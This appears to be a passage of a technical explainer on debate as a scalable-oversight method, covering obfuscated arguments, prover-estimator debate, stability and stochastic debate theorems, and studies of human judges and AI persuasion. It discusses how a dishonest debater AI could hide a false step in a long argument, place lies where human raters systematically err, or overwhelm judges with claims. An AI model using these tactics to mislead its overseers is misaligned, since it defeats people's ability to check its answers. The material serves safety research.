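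*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one way to fill this gap. If A claims to know whether various intervals contain a factor, B can test whether A has that ability at all. B picks two large primes, multiplies them and shows only the product to a fresh copy of A that hasn't seen the debate. It then asks whether a certain interval contains a factor. B knows the answer because it made the number. The post calls such a question a trapdoor instance, and the debate becomes:

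1. A writes out a transcript that relies on D's answers.
2. B either names an entry that it says is wrong or puts a trapdoor question to a fresh copy of A.
3. If the copy claims to know the answer, B may continue the debate on that question, and it can win if the answer is false.
4. If the copy says "I don't know", B has to name an entry in the original transcript after all.

When this works, B can catch A in a lie about a question whose answer B planted, without having to find the flaw in A's argument. This requires that B can produce questions of the relevant kind along with their answers, and that A can't tell them from the questions that come up in real debates. If B's primes are unusual, the copy of A could notice this and admit ignorance only when B is testing it.

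The first condition can fail. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to get a particular kind of output is to try one input after another. In a proof-of-work puzzle, the solver is given a string x and must find a second string w so that hashing the two together gives an output of a prescribed form, such as one that begins with 60 zeros in binary. This takes about 10^18 attempts on average. B can't plant an answer, because making a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one. If the puzzle lets B choose the target output, B can plant an answer easily by picking x and w at random, hashing them and announcing the result as the target.

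So B needs some freedom in setting the question. One general method would be for B to pick a question and a possible answer at random, and to reverse the question whenever the answer fails. But the reversed question may be much harder for an honest debater. For example, a computer can easily determine whether a network has a route between two points that is shorter than some limit. Nobody knows an efficient way to determine whether it has one longer than the limit that never visits the same point twice, which is an NP-hard problem.

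A reader of the post raised the simpler objection that a fresh copy of A could always answer "I don't know". The rules above don't penalize this answer, so B would again have to choose among entries that it can't tell apart. The post's team replied that repeated "I don't know" answers should count as evidence against A. But that would require an argument that B's questions are about as hard as those in A's transcript, and the team didn't know how to state such a condition in a useful way. The trapdoor proposal therefore doesn't solve the problem as it stands.

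### How often real arguments are like this

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the same result as a full examination of the argument. The paper on prover-estimator debate says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work and suggests that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. This is a strong conclusion, given that a small team wrote and reviewed the 2020 arguments themselves.

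Barnes has become less certain. In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, she suggested that obfuscated arguments may require special circumstances that researchers could learn to recognise. The debater has to spread the probability of error evenly over many claims, which is easy with intervals of candidate factors but might be difficult elsewhere. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* a year later, she wrote that her recipe for constructing these arguments may not work under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have relied too little on independent lines of evidence, which would have limited the damage from a single error.

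Irving thinks weak forms of obfuscation are common. They occur whenever the task is to find the best of something. Suppose A spends a day looking for the cheapest supplier and claims to have found it, but suspects that another day's search would turn up a cheaper one. A's claim probably has a flaw that A can't locate, but B can find it by searching for longer. Irving suggests settling such cases by checking whether the result changes when either debater gets more resources. Factoring is different because extra work brings no visible progress until a factor is found. Irving hopes that all such problems have some additional structure that a protocol could exploit.

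In 2024, a critic and a defender of debate discussed a more familiar dispute online, in which an inventor shows off a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You argue against the inventor, and the judge is your boss, who knows no physics and is impressed when the box powers an appliance. The defender proposed that you break your case into claims: energy can't be created, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no endless source of it. The inventor would have to dispute one of these, and the debate would narrow until it reached something the boss could check, such as the result of an experiment. The critic replied that no practical number of experiments would rule out every possible machine unless the boss understood concepts like entropy.

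The defender accepted that this approach would probably encounter obfuscated arguments. If the inventor offers a long technical explanation, you may know from theory that it is wrong without being able to find the error. The defender proposed questioning a fresh copy of the inventor, which in another context would agree that perpetual motion is impossible. This could work well when a false conclusion conflicts with something A must affirm in other debates. It is less promising for an isolated claim, such as whether a particular contract contains a loophole, because A can give the same false answer every time without contradicting itself elsewhere.

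The examples suggest that obfuscation does most harm when the honest side has no short, robust argument. The honest side can use the primality test for RSA-2048 and the conservation of energy against the inventor, but it may have nothing comparable in a debate about an unknown language. Barnes cites unsupervised translation as a case where a compact argument seems to be missing, though she allows that such cases may be rare. The judge's familiarity with the subject also matters. Barnes told Filan that she might notice an oddly complicated approach in a debate about mechanics, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

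There is little experimental evidence to settle the matter. Irving wrote in 2025 that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so it is not reassuring that they didn't report it. He wants more human debates, as well as datasets that specifically test for obfuscated arguments. Barnes would like to see well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate and are required to reach the right answer almost every time. Many studies test only whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. That requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow, and a shallow debate leaves little room for an argument in which a flaw would be hard to find.

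Barnes also hopes for a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument if the debaters could quickly have found a flaw had there been one, and rejects it otherwise. No existing protocol does this in general. Prover-estimator debate makes a more modest change. B estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to say which one is false.

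## Prover-estimator debate and its stability condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that a coding AI would not have to document every line in advance, while protecting debater B, the estimator, from obfuscated arguments. Debater A, the prover, gives the top layer of its argument. B assigns a probability to each piece, and A then picks one piece to expand in the next round. Finding a mistake therefore becomes A's job instead of B's, and A has to find it in B's probabilities.

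It is hard to find a bug by reading code, and often easier to see where bugs are likely and ask for tests. When A writes code in this protocol, it would supply those tests, and B might doubt that any one of them proves much but still find them convincing together. If A submits one giant function that is almost certainly full of bugs, B can give low probabilities to A's claims about it, and A won't be able to show which of those probabilities is unreasonable.

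### The debate round by round

Before the first round, A answers the question yes or no, and B states the probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol then draws yes with that probability and no otherwise, and gives A a small opening reward if the draw matches A's answer.

1. A says whether B's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. A splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule determines what the subclaims imply, for example that the claim is true if all of them are true, or if most are.
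3. B gives a probability for each subclaim. These estimates can depend on one another, so B can say that the second subclaim is probably false if the first is true.
4. The protocol draws answers to all the subclaims from B's probabilities and applies the rule. Averaged over many draws, the result is the probability that B's new estimates imply for the current claim. If it differs from B's earlier estimate in the direction that A named, A wins the difference. If it differs in the other direction, A loses it. If A said "about right", nobody wins anything.
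5. A picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a human judges the current claim, and the protocol compares B's estimate with the verdict. The payoffs are zero-sum. If the human needs to see part of the proof behind the claim, a fresh copy of A supplies it, so A can't tailor the proof to the path the debate has taken.

Suppose a researcher's modelling assumption is justified and A says so, but B puts the probability at 30%. A answers that this is too low and cites nine published papers, all supporting the assumption, with the majority deciding whether it is justified. If B now admits that the papers are sound, its new estimates imply a probability near 100%, and A earns a reward for the gap of 70 percentage points. To stay consistent, B must maintain that there is a 70% chance that at least five of the nine papers are unsound. Even if B spreads this doubt evenly,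 it can't give each paper more than about a 61% chance of being sound. A picks one, a person reads it and finds it sound, and B is off by 39 percentage points. B can therefore delay being caught, but this only reduces its error from 70 points to 39.

B can also make an honest A lose rounds before A exposes B's error. Suppose B says 30% and A correctly objects that this is too low. B can then give estimates for the papers that imply only 10%, and A loses the round because the new figure is lower still. The rewards therefore grow by a fixed factor each round. If B loses 1 point for a complete error in the first round, and this penalty grows tenfold with each round, an honest A can lose at most 111 points in the first three rounds. A then gains 200 points by exposing an error of 20 percentage points in the fourth. The factor has to be large enough that A's final gain exceeds its earlier losses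 even when the error it exposes is as small as it can be.

### Why a flaw that nobody can find earns A nothing

Suppose A splits a false claim into q subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold, and neither debater knows which one is false. B no longer has to guess and can instead state that one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one.

With ten subclaims, B rates each as 90% likely to be true. B also says that exactly one is false, so its estimates imply that the ten can't all be true together. This agrees with its view that the main claim is false, so A gains nothing from the consistency check. A must then choose a subclaim and bet on whether B's estimate is too low or too high. If A bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages to zero,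 with the gains and losses reversed. To gain on average, A would have to know more than B about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same example by the size of B's error. The subclaim A chooses will usually be true, so B is off by only 1/q. If A obfuscates again in the next round, B is off by at most 1/q². With ten subclaims and six levels, the error is one in a million. In the earlier form of recursive debate, one in a million was B's chance of catching the lie, whereas here it is the size of the error that A can still point out.

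In the same example, if A knew where the flaw was and B didn't, A could pick the false subclaim, say that 90% was too high and gain 0.9. The theory rules this out by assuming that both debaters can use the same heuristics.

### What the theorems guarantee

One condition for an honest A is *A-provability*, which means that a single strategy within A's abilities can correctly answer the original question, every subclaim at every level and the basic facts at the bottom. The strategy may fail on a small share of questions.

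Irving explains why the theory needs this condition. Mathematicians can extend a table of answers into a polynomial, so that two different tables give polynomials that disagree almost everywhere. A single false answer would then change most of the polynomial's values, and there would always be plenty of independent evidence against it. But those values may be far harder to calculate than the original answers, so A would be defending its claim with facts it has no way to know.

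The other condition is stability, which limits how far small errors in B's estimates can change the conclusion. When both conditions hold, the guarantees in the July 2026 revision of the paper have the following form, where R is the opening reward A receives if B agrees with A's answer.

- Completeness: an honest A whose argument satisfies both conditions can secure an average reward of nearly R or more, whatever B does and however much computing power B has.
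- Soundness: for every strategy A might use, there is a B that needs only somewhat more computation and holds A's average reward to about R times the fraction of questions that A answers correctly, plus a small error η.

An A that answers 80% of questions correctly can therefore count on little more than 0.8R, while an honest A can get almost all of R. If A commits to a strategy first and B responds as well as it can, A does best by answering all but a small fraction of questions correctly. This is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The guarantee is weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate because the B that wins here depends on which A it faces. Soundness also limits only A's average payoff across questions, so the payoff in any particular debate may not show who was right.

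The soundness proof builds B's estimates by repeated correction. B starts by treating every combination of answers to the subclaims as equally likely. Whenever A has a way of betting against the estimates that makes a noticeable profit on average, the proof shifts them in the direction that removes the profit. A general theorem about this kind of correction limits how many are needed. The final estimates may well be wrong, but A can't profitably bet against them. The corrections use the correct answers, which nobody has when the questions are hard, so the proof shows that a suitable B exists but not that training would find it.

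### How thinly B can spread a lie

B can also use the strategy that protects it from a dishonest A against an honest one. Suppose A's claim is true and rests on 100 steps, all correct, and the claim would fail if any step did. B says that the claim is certainly false because exactly one step is false, and gives each step a 1% chance of being that one. These estimates are consistent with one another, and the largest error A can find is one percentage point. If the step A challenges rests on 100 smaller ones, B can do the same again and reduce its error on each to a hundredth of a percentage point.

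An argument's stability, ρ (rho), measures how much errors in its subclaims can affect its main claim. If the probabilities of the subclaims are off by at most ε, the probability of the main claim can change by at most ρ × ε. B can therefore shrink its error by at most a factor of ρ at each level. Researchers conducting a meta-analysis typically run a similar check, leaving out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds.

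Li and colleagues point out that stability is equivalent to *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the theory of how many questions a procedure must ask to learn something. To calculate ρ using this equivalence, one assigns each subclaim a weight so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight across all subclaims is ρ.

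For example, a panel might have 99 papers, 66 of which support a claim that a simple majority would establish. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be unsound to reverse the majority. A weight of 1/17 for each supporting paper is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. For larger panels with the same two-thirds majority, ρ approaches 4. To deny the claim outright, B has to reject about a quarter of the supporting papers on average, so it must be off by about 25 percentage points on at least one of them.

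Now suppose three sources all agree and a majority would be enough to support the claim. At least two would have to be wrong for the claim to fail, so each gets a weight of 1/2 and ρ is 1.5. B can't deny the claim without being off by at least 67 percentage points on one of the sources.

In a chain where every step must hold, such as an ordinary mathematical proof, a single error overturns the conclusion. Each of the q steps therefore needs a weight of 1, and ρ is q. Asked for an example of a claim that might lack a stable argument, Barnes replied in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that any structure in which errors accumulate is "out", including a proof that needs all its steps. For such a proof, following one path through the argument saves no work compared with examining the whole, as shown below.

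### The 2026 correction

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint contained an error caused by its definition of stability. The theorem assumed a ρ of 1/2, so errors of ten percentage points in the subclaims would move the main claim by at most five, and errors would shrink as they moved up the argument. But ρ calculated from weights is never below 1 if the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all, because some set of reversals overturns the conclusion and that set alone must weigh 1.

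The 2025 definition allowed only a small error in B's estimate for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, whatever those answers were. This describes a B whose errors are roughly independent. If each of the 66 supporting papers had an independent 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that 17 or more were unsound would be less than one in ten million, and the majority would be quite safe.

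B can instead say there is an 80% chance that all 66 papers are sound and a 20% chance that 17 of them, chosen at random, are not. Each paper still has only about a 5% chance of being unsound, but the majority now fails 20% of the time. In the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues repair the result with a definition of ρ-stability that accounts for such linked errors. The two-thirds majority, which looked almost perfectly stable under the old definition, has a ρ of 4 under the new one.

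The change also affects a remedy that the preprint proposed for fragile arguments, which was to replace every basic judgement with a vote among several independent pieces of evidence. John von Neumann used this method in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The preprint proved that, with enough independent evidence, it makes any argument stable in the old sense. Under the new measure, a chain remains fragile. If three agreeing sources support each of q steps and a majority of the three decides, each step needs a total weight of 1.5, and ρ for the whole chain is 1.5q. B only has to say that two of the three sources for some unknown step are wrong together, and B can say this even if the sources are in fact independent.

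Even under the old definition, voting could also return the wrong answer if the pieces of evidence shared an error. The protocol doesn't check for shared errors, so a judge would need some other reason to believe that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety then requires this independence.

### When the guarantee saves work

The rewards have to grow faster when arguments are less stable, because B's remaining error is smaller by the time A can expose it. Faster growth makes the opening reward a smaller share of the total, and the guarantee is meaningful only if B's margin of error η is smaller than the opening reward. In the equilibrium theorem of the July 2026 revision, η is ε/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. The bound on B's size grows with 1/η², which is ρ^(2(d+1))/ε².

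If the debaters wrote out the whole argument, it would have q^d pieces at the bottom level. Each additional level multiplies the size of the full argument by q and the bound on B's size by ρ². The bound therefore grows more slowly than the full argument only if ρ² is less than q. It is only an upper bound, so a better proof might show that a smaller B is enough, and a trained B might need much less computation than the bound allows.

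| Argument | q | ρ | ρ² | Growth of the bound compared with the full argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources, all in agreement, majority decides | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | slower |
| Six of nine papers in favour, majority decides | 9 | 3 | 9 | the same |
| 66 of 99 papers in favour, majority decides | 99 | 3.9 | 15 | slower |
| 50 of 99 papers in favour, majority decides | 99 | 50 | 2,500 | faster |
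| Ten steps that must all hold | 10 | 10 | 100 | faster |

A two-thirds majority is good enough when there are many papers but doesn't help when there are nine. In the last two rows, getting the guarantee takes more work than writing everything out.

Even in the favourable rows, the saving may take many levels to appear. The bound in the 2025 preprint includes a factor of q × 2^(2q), because B must track a probability for every combination of answers to q subclaims. For three subclaims, this factor is 192. With ε at 0.1, and even ignoring the bound's other factors, the bound for three agreeing sources would fall below the size of the full argument only after about 38 levels. For 99 papers, the factor is about 4 × 10^61, and the same drop would take more than 75 levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant that doesn't grow with the length of the question. A debate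 over a few well-chosen pieces of evidence per claim is much closer to what the theorem covers than one over a whole literature.

### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title "a bit misleading".

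Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch based on debate, asked her why and suggested two possible reasons. She might have already known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, so the result would be new mainly to other people. Or she might think that the B in the proof needs too much computation to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem, in which the judge has to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. She said nobody had denied that a judge could achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

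Irving agreed with her first comment. The post claims only that stability is "required for usefulness, but not for safety". If A has no stable argument for a true answer, B may be able to deny A the reward it deserves. But B can also prevent A from being rewarded for lying, and the proof of this doesn't depend on stability.

Both positions can be tested on a correct but unstable argument. Suppose that A defends a true claim with a proof of five levels, where each claim rests on 100 steps that must all hold. The bottom level has ten billion steps, and A can answer a question about any of them. Suppose also that the rewards grow fourfold each round, which is roughly what a two-thirds majority would require. The opening reward is then 1/4,096 of the penalty for a complete error in the last round.

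If B admits that the claim is true, its loss equals the opening reward. If B denies the claim and says at every level that one unknown step is false, it loses nothing at the start. By the last round, B is off by only one part in ten billion, and that error is its total loss. B loses less than a two-millionth as much by denying the truth as by admitting it. If A defended a false claim with an obfuscated argument of the same shape, it would also end up with almost nothing.

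The payoffs in the two cases are practically the same, so Barnes is right that the protocol doesn't distinguish honest arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones. The reply also holds, because A gained no more from the false claim than from the true one. The protocol here gives A no incentive to tell the truth, and B no incentive to admit it.

Completeness guarantees that an honest A with stable arguments can earn a known minimum reward, so developers could compare A's average reward after training with that minimum. If A's reward were well below it, they would know not to rely on A's answers, but not whether A had been lying or had been telling the truth with fragile arguments.

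Doubly-efficient debate would accept the same proof, so the older protocol is more useful for long proofs when A can feasibly write out the full transcript.

A similar problem affects the coding example that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to motivate their protocol. The claim "The program behaves as intended in most of these tests" can have a stable argument behind it, but the argument for "No part of this change opens a security hole" is a chain, since one bad function would make the claim false. A coding AI could use prover-estimator debate to defend the first claim with a selection of tests. For the second, it might still have to write the complete documentation that the protocol was meant to make unnecessary.

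How much this matters depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Barnes sees a trade-off between stability and compactness, the size of the argument. In her view, the key measure is how quickly the debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest as it moves through the tree of claims. A fragile argument with few parts may therefore be easier to judge than a more stable one with a great many.

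Pfau proposed a way to measure how common stable arguments are. The debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of theorem X uses theorem Y, and only they can see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the judge can't find the answer by checking the mathematics. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, as a researcher would when advising on what to try next. Pfau noted that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

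### Penalising fragile arguments directly

Li and colleagues replace B's estimates with a simpler test. A splits its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. B calculates ρ for those answers, using the weights described above. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, A loses immediately. Otherwise, B chooses one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human checks the last claim.

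B doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If A's main claim is false, some of its answers must be false too, and correcting them would overturn the conclusion. By the definition of the weights, these false answers have a combined weight of at least 1, while the total weight is at most ρ. B therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and at least 1/ρ^d over the whole debate. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, this probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 710 debates give B at least an even chance of exposing a lie. For panels of 99 papers, the full argument would have about 9.5 billion pieces.

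The number of debates grows by a factor of ρ with each level rather than ρ², so the new protocol is more efficient than full expansion whenever ρ is less than q. This now includes the case of six papers out of nine, which previously only matched full expansion. The guarantee also holds for every question, and B's strategy doesn't depend on which A it faces. But each debate ends with a question to a human, so people would have to answer 710 questions in this example, compared with one in doubly-efficient debate.

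An honest A with a fragile proof does no better here. It loses as soon as B calculates ρ, without anyone checking whether its steps are right. Raising the limit to q would prevent this but would also remove the saving. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgement. They argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on such judgements at every step and would fail if any one were wrong.

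There is also a proof that no change to the rules can remove the restriction while human judgement remains a black box. It applies even if the checker can see the whole tree of claims, has help from an honest B and can question A as much as it likes. If every split in the argument has a stability of at least ρ and the basic questions are all different, the checker still needs on the order of ρ^d human answers to tell a true claim from a false one reliably.

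## Human judgement treated as an oracle

Li and colleagues point out that all earlier theoretical work on debate relies on a human-judgement oracle. The same oracle represents both the debaters' predictions of human answers and the real answers that the judge collects. But an AI can mispredict what people will answer, and people can answer wrongly, and these errors cause different problems.

### Debaters who mispredict people

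An honest debater A can lose the deterministic debate by mispredicting a single opinion, so the error rate A can tolerate depends on the length of the argument. If A mispredicts one opinion in a thousand and debater B finds every error, A wins with an argument of 1,000 opinions with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To win 95% of the time, A could make only one error in about 19,500 predictions. To win as often with an argument ten times as long, A would need an error rate one tenth as high.

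An honest B has an easier task because it only has to name one false step and can pick the one it is surest about. This advantage disappears if a dishonest A puts its only false step on a borderline question, where B can't be sure what a rater would say.

The 37% figure assumes an opponent that misses nothing. In practice, A and B would probably be copies of the same model and would often mispredict people in the same way. B would then miss A's mistakes, which helps A when it is honest but also lets false steps through when A is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results still hold if the debaters can consult only an approximately correct oracle.

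### The protocol for people who disagree

In the extension to uncertain answers, A states probabilities and can therefore be slightly wrong without losing. The debate produces the transcript one entry at a time:

1. A states the probability that the next entry is yes, given the earlier entries on which it depends.
2. Fresh copies of A and B each pick a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part.
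3. If the result is no larger than A's probability, the entry is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. B either accepts the entry or stops the debate.
5. If B stops the debate, the judge polls people on that question. A wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to its stated probability, and otherwise B wins.

If B never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

Without the random draw, A could correctly state that 75% of raters would call a trial flawed and then record whichever answer helps its case. If the two copies pick 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the entry is yes. The result is random as long as at least one copy picks its number at random and the other can't see it before picking.

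A's probabilities will usually be slightly off, and over many steps these errors could change the final answer. The theorem therefore requires the program M to satisfy a *Lipschitz condition*. Suppose another oracle's probability of answering yes differs from the real one's by at most δ on every question. M is K-Lipschitz if switching to that oracle changes M's own probability of answering yes by less than K × δ.

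A program that makes one query and returns the answer has a K of 1. A program that polls 1,001 people on the same question and returns the majority answer has a K of about 3 if 80% of people agree. But a program that makes 1,000 queries and returns yes only if every answer is yes can have a K in the hundreds. If every answer is certain to be yes, the program always returns yes. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being no, the program returns yes only 36.8% of the time. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the oracle has changed the result by 63.2 points, so K is at least 632.

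The number of people the judge has to ask grows with K², and K can be as large as roughly T, the number of steps. The protocol therefore saves human work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are most interested in the case where K stays constant however long the program runs.

### Twenty million opinions on one step

Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires very high precision. It sets d to 150 × K, and the judge accepts A's probability only if the poll result is within 1/(4d) of it. For K = 1, that is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. An honest A has to be within 1/1,200 of the true rate so that random error in the poll is unlikely to make it lose.

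The judge draws 192 × d² × ln(100) samples, which is about 19.9 million for d = 150. At five minutes per opinion, checking one challenged step would take more than 800 years of full-time work. For K = 10, the judge would need about two billion opinions.

In the caffeine meta-analysis, suppose A says that 75% of raters would call a trial flawed, and the true figure is 74%. A is off by six times the judge's tolerance and would almost certainly lose a challenge. A poll of 1,000 people couldn't reliably detect such a small error, because its typical error is about 1.4 points.

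In the proof, A estimates its probabilities by consulting the oracle repeatedly, about 50 million times per step for a debate of 1,000 steps. An AI can do this without involving people, but the samples would come from its own model of human opinion. If that model is off by one percentage point, taking more samples won't correct the error.

These constants only had to make the proof work, and nobody tried to make them small. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on polling errors, would give the same confidence with one sixth of the samples. Replacing 150 with 15 would still leave the honest side with an advantage. By the same proof, the judge would accept a correct claim at least 57% of the time and a false one at most 45% of the time, instead of 60% and 40%. Together, the two changes would widen the tolerance to 1.7 percentage points and reduce the poll to about 33,000 opinions, which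 is still far too many to collect for a typical training example.

The version that Irving checked in Lean uses different constants from the published proof, which is the source of the 20 million figure. The 2023 paper advises readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants". In the Lean version, the protocol supplies the random draw instead of having the debaters generate it. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the notes that accompany the code, the Lean proof covers correctness but not yet memory use, and it counts only oracle questions towards running time. It also uses a slightly less demanding Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem a little stronger. Irving (2023) called the paper "just a baby step" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*.

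### When most people are wrong

The stochastic theorem can handle random errors by the judge. Suppose 60% of people recognise that a trial is flawed. A program that asks one person will be wrong 40% of the time, but a program that asks 101 people and takes the majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. If only 40% recognise the flaw, the majority of 101 people will be wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people makes this worse.

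The theorem doesn't protect against such a *systematic error*, because it defines the correct answer as the one the program reaches with the oracle's help. If 60% of people would wrongly call the trial sound, an honest A predicts that answer and an honest B has no reason to object. Having people read every step wouldn't help, because the debate reproduces the mistake they would have made if they had carried out the whole plan themselves.

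Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is "fallible in many ways". They ask whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions or a randomly chosen set. They also note that developers usually train a reward model, an AI that imitates human ratings, on a limited number of real ratings. Using such a model as the judge would add its own errors to those of the raters.

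A low overall rate of human error offers little protection when a dishonest debater can choose where to put its false step. Suppose people are systematically wrong about one opinion in 1,000. The million-step meta-analysis described earlier contains 50,000 opinions, so a lie could survive a challenge in about 50 places, and B might lose even after pointing to the false step.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same danger in safety research done by AI agents. Optimisation tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and they may all make the same mistakes because they share training data.

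*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. However, if most people hold the same misconception, most jurors probably will too.

### Letting debater B reject human answers

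In 2025, Irving proposed a way to make debate tolerate some systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The debate then has three additional rules:

1. B chooses a classifier, a rule that marks certain questions as unreliable.
2. The classifier may mark no more than a fraction ε of all questions.
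3. If the debate reaches a marked question, B can replace the human answer with any answer it likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when it has an argument that would survive errors on any such fraction of questions. Suppose ε is 5% and A claims that 66 of 99 papers support an assumption. If the only questions are whether each paper is sound, B can reject four of them, which still leaves A with a majority of 62. But if A's case depended on one crucial paper, B could reject that paper and win.

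It is hard to decide which set of questions the 5% applies to. If the set contains a million questions of the kind people normally answer, B can mark 50,000 of them, so it could reject all 99 papers and defeat any argument about the assumption. A reader made a similar objection with an example from computing, in which B can reject every answer relevant to one program because those answers are a tiny share of the answers about all programs.

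Developers could instead count only the questions that debates reach, which they can observe after training the debaters. But then they have less reason to assume that people are wrong only 5% of the time. Irving warns that debaters could steer towards strange questions, most of which are among the few that people get wrong. Good performance on ordinary questions therefore wouldn't show that the debate is safe.

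In practice, B also can't write down the classifier's verdict on every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of B, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate reaches a question for a human, the protocol resets Cliff to its saved state and has Cliff decide whether to reject the answer. It also tests Cliff on randomly chosen questions to make sure Cliff doesn't reject too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to build Cliff up gradually during the debate. Different parts of an argument can lead to the same question, so it isn't clear how to divide the permitted rejections among those parts.

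Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion was to have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of questions and compare their answers with those of ordinary raters. This would reveal errors that extra care can fix, but not those that the experts share. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. That would show how much protection developers can have while keeping the system useful, which may be less than they need.

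### Checking an AI that is usually right

Judges also tend to trust a system that has been right before. In *Confirmation Bias* (AAAI 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested whether people could catch such a system's errors. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and revised their probabilities again. Half of them also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

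GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who saw its suggestions were right on 73% and those who didn't were right on 74%, not a significant difference. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have done slightly better than either group.

Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less than when the answer was right, so the research had some value, but many people assumed the answer was confirmed if they found nothing to contradict it. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

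The main experiment didn't include debates. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants a one-turn debate, with one AI-written argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it without seeing the debates scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Those who saw the debates scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model.

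A judge in doubly-efficient debate would have much more help than these participants, who had to find the relevant evidence themselves. B would take the judge directly to the passage about students who dropped out of a trial. Carro and colleagues found that reading full debates between AI systems helped people correct mistaken beliefs. But a judge who knows that A gave the answer and B is disputing it might still favour A because A is usually right. Developers could reduce this bias by asking the judge only whether the trial has a clear flaw, without saying what either debater claims.

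### Rhetoric inside a single question

A persuasive debater could also give its judges mistaken beliefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI systems shifted people's agreement with policy positions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI raised donations to charity above the level after a neutral conversation, and this increase was more than three times as large as the one professional canvassers achieved.

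Much of the advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited an AI to roughly human length and speed. It made an average of about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

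Most of the effect on political opinions had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. In training, though, the judge's verdict immediately determines the debaters' reward, so a rater's later change of mind would come too late.

These were not debates over questions with known answers, and the persuader had no opponent. The results still suggest that limiting what a judge reads would help. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge reads only the disputed step and the entries it depends on, so A can't surround a false claim with 36 others.

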